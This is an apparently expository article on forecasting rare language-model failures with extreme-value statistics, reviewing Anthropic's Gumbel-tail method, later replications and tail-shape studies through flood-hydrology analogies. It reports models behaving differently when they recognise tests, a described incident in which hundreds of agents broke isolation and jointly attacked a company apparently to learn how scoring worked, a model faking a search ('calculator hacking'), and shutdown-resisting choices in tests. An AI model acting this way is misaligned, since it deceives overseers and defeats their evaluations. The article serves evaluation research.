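Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but never mistakes real users' prompts for tests. The measured failure rate will be one fifth of the rate in use. If 3,000 test prompts produce no failures, only about 600 of them provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognized every test, any number of prompts without a failure would provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. More prompts reduce chance error but cannot correct this bias, just as more years of snowmelt floods do not help estimate the size of a hailstorm flood.

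Tests can also produce failures that would be less likely in ordinary use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe cyber evaluations in which developers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) affected real systems. Such failures are evidence of what the agents can do, but their frequency in the evaluations is not an estimate of their frequency in a product with the safeguards on.

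The model itself also changes between tests. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence applies only to the configuration the developer tested, and that changing the model, its tools or its instructions can make the evidence out of date.

### When many agents fail together

In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident that July during a cyber evaluation of OpenAI agents. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined one attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Such a motive is another reason behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour in use.

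The incident shows that failures can be strongly dependent. Suppose earlier tests had found that a single agent joins an attack once in 1,000 runs. If 1,200 agents acted independently, an average of 1.2 would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. If they always acted alike, none would join in 999 runs out of 1,000, and all 1,200 would join in the remaining one. The average is still 1.2 per run, so an accurate forecast of the average would not show how bad the worst case could be.

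Pan and colleagues report that agents based on the same model often fail together, so an engineer cannot multiply their separate failure probabilities to find the chance that all of them fail. Neighbouring rivers also tend to flood together. Smith and colleagues count 125 gauges where Hurricane Agnes set records in 1972. A flood on one river usually doesn't cause a flood on the next, but agents that exchange messages can spread a failure. Testing agents one at a time would miss failures that spread this way.

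The formula for correlated river gauges gives a sense of how little evidence a large group can provide. If the outcomes of 1,200 agents in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth

1,200/(1 + 1,199 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent observations. A run in which none of the 1,200 agents misbehaves is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the number suggests. To estimate how often a group fails, a developer has to repeat the whole run many times and count runs instead of agents. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a group failure would put an upper limit of about 1% on its chance per run, whether each run contained ten agents or a thousand.

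## Anthropic's 2025 forecasts of rare model behaviour

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on a failure rate, and a few thousand prompts without a failure leave that limit far too high to be useful for a billion queries. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing. They measure how close each test prompt comes to producing a failure and extrapolate from the ten that come closest, as a hydrologist extrapolates from the largest floods on record.

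### A probability for each prompt

A language model generates text partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal 99 times can produce a harmful answer the hundredth time. The probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer is called its elicitation probability, p.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five responses per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 1,554 did. The share of all responses that were unsafe hardly differed, at 7.50% and 7.54%. Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the average failure rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail.

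The most direct way to measure p is to sample many responses and count the failures, but a hundred samples cannot measure a p of one in a million. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the chance that the model would write exactly that sentence, using the probabilities it assigns to each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model and works for extremely small probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this shortcut and estimates the chance of any harmful response, with fewer samples than simple counting needs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of p could improve the forecasts.

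### A straight line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability cannot exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so a straight line can continue indefinitely. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, 10% has −0.83 and 50% has 0.37.

The next step is to rank the m evaluation prompts by score and estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The survival probability S is the chance that a new prompt would score higher. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a graph in the original paper that the prompt ranked i gets S = i/(m + 1). This is the formula that the USGS preferred for ranking floods. Ordinary least squares then fits a line to the ten points:

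ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

pₙ = exp[−exp(−ψₙ)]

In flood terms, pₙ is the return level for a return period of n queries. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method because the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution is a straight line on such a plot. It amounts to the peaks-over-threshold method with the shape parameter ξ fixed at zero.

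Suppose a shop wants to know how often its customer-service model might reveal one customer's address to another. It measures p for 1,000 prompts. The table shows four of the ten highest values. We invented these values to lie exactly on a line.

| Rank | Elicitation probability p | Score ψ | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00100 | −1.933 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.00061 | −2.002 | −6.22 |
| 5 | 0.00030 | −2.094 | −5.30 |
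| 10 | 0.00017 | −2.163 | −4.61 |

The line has a = −10 and b = −26.24. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 26.24)/(−10), or −1.47, and p is 1.3%. For a billion queries, the score is −0.55 and p is 18%. None of the 1,000 test prompts had more than a 0.1% chance of revealing an address.

### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk, forecast as pₙ, is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. For the shop, the forecast is 1.3% for 100,000 queries. This measure matters most if a user who finds the worst prompt can send it repeatedly.

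The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Reading the line in the other direction, from score to share of prompts, gives the forecast. A threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.83, and the share at that score on the shop's line is one prompt in 59 million.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

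1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

To forecast the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure in n queries, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for rarer ones. In our example, the top 1% of prompts alone would produce about 0.55 failures per 100,000 queries on average. The aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is therefore at least 42%, even though the worst single prompt fails only about once in 80 attempts. At a million queries the aggregate risk is above 99%, and the expected number of failures becomes more informative.

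### Results against larger samples

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 prompts. They divided the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast of worst-query risk with the measured value. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

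A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. Here p was the probability that it chose the misaligned option.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

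| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The aggregate-risk tests used up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts. The tests therefore could not include any prompt too rare to appear in that pool.

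For worst-query risk on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method did better with 900 evaluation prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, the case Anthropic's summary highlights, where 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

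The errors for misaligned choices are much smaller partly because of the scale. An error of 0.1 in the score changes a probability of 10% by a factor of about 1.25, but a probability of one in ten billion by a factor of about ten. An exact harmful sentence usually has a tiny probability, while one of two options often has a large one.

The tests of behaviour frequency covered a limited range. With 100,000 prompts per topic, the researchers could not measure frequencies below about one in 100,000. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, they made forecasts only when fewer than one in 1,000 had passed the threshold. The true frequency therefore had to lie between about one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, a range of two powers of ten. An average error of 0.76 is useful in that range, but not negligible.

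In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues measured p by sampling up to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a key piece of the requested information. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the evaluation. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the highest p rose from below 50% in the evaluation to above 50% in the deployment.

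Forecasts were less successful as a guide to allocating computing power for red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. The options were to generate many prompts with one model or fewer prompts with a better model that needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power per prompt. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The success rate rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Smaller differences are harder to predict, but a wrong choice also matters less when the difference is small.

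### The case for a Gumbel tail

Jones and colleagues expect a straight line partly because of an analogy with training. As developers use more computing power to train a model, its average loss, which is −ln p for the correct text, falls along a power law. Searching n prompts for the one with the highest p also resembles optimization. If −ln p for the best prompt falls as a power of n in the same way, then

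−ln(−ln max p) ≈ A ln n + B

for some constants A and B, which is the straight line they fit. They also appeal to the theorem that the maxima of many distributions tend towards a Gumbel.

The analogy is suggestive but weak, because each step of training builds on the one before, whereas the prompts in a random sample are independent. The theorem has the same weaknesses here as for rainfall, where short records made the tails look lighter than they were and convergence to the limit was often too slow for it to be reliable.

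The log-normal baseline assumes normally distributed scores, whose maxima also tend towards a Gumbel distribution. Its larger errors are therefore evidence for fitting only the highest scores, but not evidence that ξ is zero. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare the line with a tail whose shape parameter could vary. They suggest testing the fit of each extreme-value distribution in future work.

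### The error of a ten-point line

Even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores cannot determine its slope precisely. Let β be the true increase in score each time prompts become rarer by a factor of e (about 2.72). In the shop's example, β is 0.1. The gap between the two highest scores averages β, the next gap averages β/2, and the gap below the score ranked i averages β/i. Schwarzer and Niekum use Alfréd Rényi's result that these gaps are independent and exponentially distributed.

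Multiplying each gap by its rank gives nine independent estimates of β, each with a standard deviation equal to β itself. Their average has a standard error of

β/√9 = β/3

or 33%. No unbiased estimate from the ten scores alone can be more precise.

The next table applies an error of one third to the shop's forecasts. The line pivots around the middle of its ten points, so the forecast error grows with distance from them. The last column gives the factor by which the number of queries would have to change to produce the same error.

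| Queries | Worst-query risk, slope a third too low | Correct slope | Slope a third too high | Equivalent error in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.9% | factor of 8 |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 3.1% | 7.3% | factor of 17 |
| 1 billion | 5.5% | 18% | 35% | factor of 165 |

A forecast of the worst of a billion queries could therefore really be for the worst of six million or 165 billion. The behaviour frequency is even less certain. The correct line puts prompts with a p above 10% at one in 59 million, but the two wrong slopes give one in 31 billion and one in 2.6 million. In a billion queries, the shop would expect probably no such prompts at the first of these two rates and about 400 at the second.

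The least-squares fit has a larger error than the theoretical minimum. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the fitted scores rise on average 1.32 times as fast as they should. From the error they report for 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, we calculate that the slope has a standard deviation of 0.56 times its true value. The line is too steep because the ranking formula places the highest scores too close together on the rarity axis, and because the method fits rarity against score before solving for the score.

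A line that is too steep produces forecasts that are too high. For an exactly straight tail and an extrapolation ratio of 100, Schwarzer and Niekum find that the average forecast for n queries equals the worst-query score expected from 4.6n queries. For a ratio of a million, their formula gives about 86n queries.

This bias is consistent with the original results. Jones and colleagues found that their misuse forecasts of worst-query risk were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. We roughly estimate that if the tail were exactly straight, forecasts would be too low a little under 40% of the time at a ratio of 100. The tendency to overestimate may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the models.

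Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias on a straight tail, but most of the random error remains. In their example with 44 evaluation prompts, the corrections reduce the mean squared error only from 10.4 to about 7. Fitting the line to more scores would reduce the random error. A hundred scores would allow a standard error of 10%, but with 1,000 prompts they would make up the top tenth, where the tail may not yet be straight. Hydrologists face the same compromise when they choose a threshold for floods.

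### How much further a billion is

Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries need "only slightly more extrapolation" on their log-log plot. Their tests of worst-query risk had extrapolation ratios of 10 to 900. The upper end exceeds the 100 to 200 that dam engineers accept with extra evidence. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion queries would be a ratio of a million.

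On the plot, a ratio of a million spans six powers of ten, three times the distance from 1,000 prompts to 100,000. If the line stays straight, the error in the score from a wrong slope is about 2.5 times as large. The word "slightly" already understates this increase, because the error in the equivalent number of queries rises from a factor of 8 to a factor of 165.

A bend in the tail causes larger errors, and tests that extrapolate less far can miss it. Suppose the scores have a shape parameter ξ of 0.1 instead of zero. By our rough calculation, the fit's upward bias would nearly offset the bend at a ratio of 100, so the average forecast would be close to the truth. At a ratio of a million, prompts would exceed the average forecast level more than 30 times as often as forecast. The evaluation scores would not reveal the bend either, because an estimate of ξ from ten values has a standard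 error of about 0.3. Accurate forecasts at 100,000 queries are therefore only weak evidence that forecasts at a billion will be accurate.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts have no uncertainty intervals, depend on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and may come from an evaluation set too small to show the extreme tail. The tests changed only the number of prompts, not their kind, whereas in real use adversaries adapt their prompts to the model and people find new uses for it. They also propose using the method after release, when a developer could update the line with new queries, which would shorten each extrapolation, and estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk.

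### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum come closest to replicating the method on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecasts underestimated the highest deployment score for all eleven.

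Forecasts can be far off even when they extrapolate to only about eight times as many prompts. In one example, Anthropic's researchers used 250 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 2,050 others. They fitted the line to the 50 highest scores, but the forecast was still too low by a factor of about 63 (1.8 powers of ten). They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but eight of the other 39 test sets had larger underestimates.

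The fit tends to overestimate when the tail is straight, so underestimates for every model suggest that the tail bends upwards or that the evaluation set lacked a rare kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues' prompts for each topic came from a single set of instructions and were probably more alike than real users' prompts. That may explain why their forecasts were usually too high, although the models and behaviours also differed.

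Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its tail easier to forecast. They repeatedly split training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where prompts try to extract a password, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training could otherwise improve forecasts by making the model riskier, so their main method allows only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models.

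Angell and colleagues also used measured elicitation probabilities to predict the risk from unseen prompts, and their predictions were accurate. They reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each and used a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the worst-query risk for the other 70%. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and almost every request would have had versions in both, so the test provides little evidence about long extrapolations or new kinds of request. Rewording alone could change the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised it from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15% on Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The ten highest scores in an evaluation can therefore depend on the exact wordings it happens to include.

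Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such tail forecasts with failure counts from a deployed model. OpenAI has compared forecasts with real use, but without extrapolating a tail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a new model wrote the next response in real ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better where the rate had changed substantially.

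The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, not to a change in users' prompts.

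The simulation is of little use for estimating much rarer failures, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. A developer could try to estimate the rates of these rarer failures by measuring p for each conversation and fitting a tail to the highest scores. The prompts would be realistic, but any mismatch between the simulation and the live system would carry over into the forecast. For calculator hacking, that mismatch caused most of a 21-fold error before any extrapolation.

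## A 2026 test of tail fits on 2,000 and 30,000 prompts

Anthropic's forecasts set the shape parameter ξ to zero instead of estimating it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated ξ from the toxicity scores of four language models to test whether it could be used to distinguish models with similar average and worst scores. No difference in ξ passed all of Zhou's checks, and three apparent findings turned out to be errors.

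Zhou tested four models with public weights: a Qwen model (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). The models completed sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing whether models produce offensive text. Detoxify, a classifier, gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou also used another language model to score how improbable the words of each completion were. This second score has no upper limit.

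Zhou set the checks before analysing the data. Two models were comparable only if they had similar average scores and similar averages over their worst tenth. Each model needed enough exceedances, and these had to fit a generalized Pareto curve according to the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. The estimate of ξ had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved by two percentage points. Finally, the two models' estimates had to differ by more than 0.10, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap.

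The first error came from a small sample. Zhou compared a model's ordinary completions with those it wrote when noise was added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances in each condition, ξ seemed to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.

### How many exceedances a difference needs

Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, prove that a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from k exceedances has a standard error of about

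(1 + ξ)/√k

when k is large and ξ is above −1/2. With 100 exceedances and a ξ of 0.91, this is 0.19. The errors of two independent estimates combine to √2 × 0.19, or 0.27, so a difference of 0.28 would arise by chance about 30% of the time (our calculation). The goodness-of-fit test could not have prevented the mistake. It checks whether each set of exceedances is compatible with some Pareto curve, and both sets can be compatible with one even when chance has pushed their fitted shapes far apart.

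The formula may be optimistic for 100 exceedances. *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007) reports simulations by Hosking and Wallis in which maximum likelihood estimated return levels less accurately than simpler methods for samples below 500. But the simpler methods are only slightly more accurate. In Ashkar and Tatsambon's own simulations with 100 observations and ξ = 0, the typical error in the level that one observation in 100 exceeds was 18% with maximum likelihood and 16% with the method of moments. The method of moments also relies on the variance, which is infinite for a Pareto tail with ξ above 0.5.

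The standard error gives a minimum sample size. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two models, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

Δ = 2.80 (1 + ξ)√(2/k)

Solving for k gives

k = 15.7 (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances for each model. Zhou sets ξ near zero and counts the top 5% of scores as exceedances, so the number of prompts is 20 times k. In the table, the exceedance counts for differences of 0.10 and above are Zhou's. We calculated the other figures from the formula, including a last column for a ξ of 0.9.

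| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts per model, ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 453,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 113,000 |
| 0.15 | 698 | 13,960 | 50,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 28,300 |

A river whose peaks pass the threshold once a year would need 1,570 years of record to supply the sample in the second row. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times the sample, the same square-root rule as in the record-length experiments on rivers. The last column also shows a limit of Zhou's result for noisy inputs, because at a ξ of about 0.9, 30,000 prompts are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more. The larger run therefore shows that the apparent rise of 0.28 was probably chance, but it could have missed a smaller effect.

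Zhou's rule is stricter than the formula because it requires two separate confidence intervals not to overlap. In simulations with a true difference of 0.15, the rule detected the difference 79% of the time with 1,000 exceedances, while the formula gives 698 as enough for 80%. Zhou therefore advises collecting about one and a half times the calculated sample. A true difference of exactly 0.10 would pass less than half the time, however large the sample, because about half of the estimates would fall below the required 0.10.

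### Scores that cannot exceed 1

More prompts removed the false difference between 0.69 and 0.97, but the estimates from the larger sample, about 0.91, were also misleading. A Detoxify score cannot exceed 1, so its far tail cannot have a positive ξ. *Web Scale on a Budget*, a 2026 paper on evaluating search systems, excludes positive values of ξ on theoretical grounds when it fits a tail to bounded scores.

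A score capped at 1 can look heavy-tailed, as an invented example shows. The logit of a score s, ln[s/(1 − s)], can take any value even though s stays between 0 and 1. Suppose 5% of completions have a logit above −4, and the logits above −4 have an exponential tail with a scale of 1.

| Share of completions scoring higher | Logit | Toxicity score | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.00 | 0.018 | |
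| 0.5% | −1.70 | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| 0.05% | 0.61 | 0.647 | 0.492 |
| 0.005% | 2.91 | 0.948 | 0.301 |
| 0.0005% | 5.21 | 0.995 | 0.046 |

Each row adds the same amount to the logit, so ξ is zero on that scale. On the original scale, the increases first grow, as they do in a heavy tail, then shrink as the score approaches 1. The logit of a small score is nearly its logarithm, and if the logarithm has an exponential tail with scale 1, the score itself has ξ = 1. A fit that starts at the 5% level therefore gives ξ near 1, but the scores cannot keep following such a heavy tail because they cannot exceed 1.

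Zhou's estimates on the original scale ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. For Mistral Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate to −1.01, because many of the remaining scores were just below 1. This time the goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve. A ξ of −1 describes scores spread evenly between the threshold and an upper limit. The standard error formula gives a meaningless zero there, and Drees and colleagues exclude shapes that low.

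After a logit transform, the fits for all four models passed the same test at the 99th percentile, and the estimated shape parameters (ξ) were near zero. Mistral Nemo's was −0.18. These results are compatible with a Gumbel-type tail, but they do not establish that ξ is exactly zero, because with about 300 exceedances each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06.

A river gauge can distort the largest floods in a similar way. When water spills over the banks and flows around the gauge, the measured discharge levels off while the river keeps growing. *NRFA Peak Flow Dataset Version 15* (Turner, Suman and colleagues, 2026), a release note for Britain's official flood records, lists 949 gauges, with 558 considered suitable for pooling and another 366 suitable only for estimating the median flood. The Blackwater at Derrymeen Bridge in Northern Ireland moved from the first group to the second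 because much of the water crosses the floodplain in large floods. Under the National River Flow Archive's *indicative suitabilities*, a gauge qualifies for the median flood if its median is likely to be within 30% of the true value. For pooling, one of the largest measured floods must usually meet the same standard. A developer could likewise trust a classifier to measure a model's typical toxicity without trusting it to rank the worst responses.

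Hydrologists can correct some of these gauges by studying the floodplain. Turner and colleagues restored Leader Water at Earlston, in Scotland, to the pooling group after better floodplain modelling. The logit transform is a weaker correction because it only stretches the scores the classifier has already given. Zhou quotes three Mistral Nemo completions. A fictional violent threat scored 0.9956 (logit 5.4), a football fan's rant scored 0.9951 (5.3) and a quoted argument scored 0.9978 (6.1). The transform separates the quoted argument from the threat, but the gap reflects the classifier's confidence that the text was toxic, which need not match how harmful it was.

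### One threshold out of five

With the logit scores, Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, the estimates for Qwen and Llama 3.1 differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair passed this test at the other four thresholds, so a study that used only the 97th percentile could have reported the difference as a finding. The result also failed the stability check, because Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 at the neighbouring thresholds.

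Statisticians normally look for the lowest threshold above which the estimate of ξ settles, as *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) describes. Zhou's estimates had not clearly settled. As the threshold rose from the 70th percentile to above the 98th, their standard deviation was 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model. Sampling error alone should be about 0.01 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest, so much of this variation probably comes from the shape of the score distribution. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) describes a way to correct for a threshold that is too low, but its estimates of ξ vary more than ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates do.

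The stability check is strict enough that, we estimate, two models with perfect Pareto tails would fail it by chance about half the time at the 97th percentile with 30,000 prompts. Zhou calls the 0.05 limit a rule of thumb. A failure is therefore a reason to withhold a claim, but it does not show that the models are the same.

Zhou's main comparison uses the 99th percentile. Zhou originally planned to use the 95th percentile of the untransformed scores, and acknowledges changing both the scale and the threshold after seeing the data. Zhou chose the 99th partly because it was supposed to pass the stability check, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's shift of more than 0.05 between the 97th and the 99th. The choice did not affect the verdict, because no pair passed every check at any of the five thresholds.

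Only one of the six pairs, Qwen and Llama 3.1, had average and worst scores similar enough to be used for the original question. The two models' shapes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Doubling the similarity tolerances would have admitted two more pairs, neither of which passed.

This is weak evidence that the two models have the same shape. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts give only about 300 exceedances, about a fifth of the 1,570 needed to detect a difference of 0.10. Zhou estimates the chance of detecting such a difference at about 46%, but that figure comes from simulations with many more exceedances. With 300, we calculate a chance of about 5%. Zhou rightly claims only that the study detected no difference of at least 0.10 in the one comparable pair.

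The second scorer gave no usable estimate of ξ. The fitted values ranged from −0.35 for Qwen to 0.13 for Mistral Nemo, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for every model. The most improbable completions included computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers. This mixture resembled a record of floods with several different causes, and a logit transform would not have helped.

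### A study that did find differences

Wang (2026) reports in *ERRORQUAKE* that tails do distinguish models with the same error rate. Wang gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored the severity of their errors from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. For each model, Wang fitted a line to the logarithm of the number of errors above each severity. With automated scoring, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but slopes whose confidence intervals did not overlap. Wang's headline figure is 85 pairs, based on human scoring. However, the raters scored only about 35 responses for each of 15 models, and 15 models form 105 pairs.

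The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wang's slope measures the tail's scale, which is much easier to estimate than ξ. A straight line on such a plot is an exponential tail, so fitting one fixes ξ at zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. By the same reasoning as for ξ, about 55 exceedances per model would be enough to detect a difference that large (our calculation).

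The slopes still depend heavily on the cut-off, which Wang chose separately for each model and which left as few as 30 errors above it. Requiring at least 200 errors reduced the number of models from 21 to 9 and distinct pairs from 30 to 10. Larger models seemed to have heavier tails under the original cut-offs, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope, but fixing the cut-off at 1.5 reversed the correlation to 0.84. Wang attributes the reversal to a real difference between moderate and severe errors, but the scale has only eight values above zero, which makes such a difference hard to distinguish from an effect of the cut-off.

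### Comparing models and forecasting failures

Zhou, working alone, tested one collection of prompts on four models of at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. The only differences in ξ that passed the study's checks were simulated. Other prompts could also give different results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the model and the source of the prompts.

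Zhou asked whether ξ differs between models, but a forecast needs its actual value. The cap on the scores distorted the estimates of 0.907 and 0.916 by nearly the same amount, so comparing them still correctly suggested that noise had made little difference. The distortion would remain in a forecast for one model, which doesn't compare two estimates.

Wang used the slope from each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but only 4 of the 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were too low. The slopes were about the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on the hard ones. Knowing the correct tail shape would not have been enough to predict that increase.

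## From 3,000 prompts to a billion queries: a worked estimate

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution as users' queries, and sees no failures. The model will then answer a billion queries, and the developer wants to know how many failures to expect.

If the developer assumes nothing about the distribution of responses, the rule of three still allows up to a million failures. To narrow the range, the developer has to use the scores of the responses that did not fail.

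### Fitting a tail to 150 scores

Assume that the severity score has no upper limit and that the developer sets the threshold u so that the top 5% of scores pass it. That leaves 150 exceedances. Under a generalized Pareto tail with scale σ and shape parameter ξ, the chance that a response scores more than y above the threshold is

P(X > u + y) = 0.05 × [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes 0.05 × e^(−y/σ).

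Suppose the fit gives a ξ of exactly zero, and a response counts as a failure once its score is 17.7σ above the threshold. The chance of failure is then 0.05 × e^(−17.7), or about one in a billion, so the developer expects about one failure in a billion queries. With an exponential tail, the highest of 150 exceedances is on average 5.6σ above the threshold. The curve therefore has to be extrapolated to about three times as far above the threshold as the worst response in the test.

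With 150 exceedances and ξ near zero, the standard error of ξ is 1/√150, or about 0.08, so a true value of 0.1 or −0.1 would not be surprising.

| True ξ | Chance of failure per query | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0.05 × e^(−17.7) | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 × 2.77^(−10) | about 1,900 |

The first row has no failures because a tail with ξ = −0.1 ends 10σ above the threshold, well below the failure level.

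An error in the scale σ changes the forecast much less. If the developer knew that ξ was zero, the standard error of σ would be about 8%, and an error of that size would change the forecast from one failure to about 0.2 or 4.

The fit still gives a tighter upper limit than the rule of three. With the scale held fixed, a ξ of 0.134, the upper end of a 90% interval, gives about 5,700 failures, while the rule of three gives a million. But the tighter limit holds only if the tail keeps the same shape up to the failure level, and the 3,000 scores are not enough to confirm that.

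### The same error on a river

A river that passes its threshold twice a year also supplies 150 exceedances in 75 years, so its ξ has the same standard error. If λ is the number of peaks above the threshold per year, the return period of a flood y above it is

T = [1 + ξy/σ]^(1/ξ) / λ

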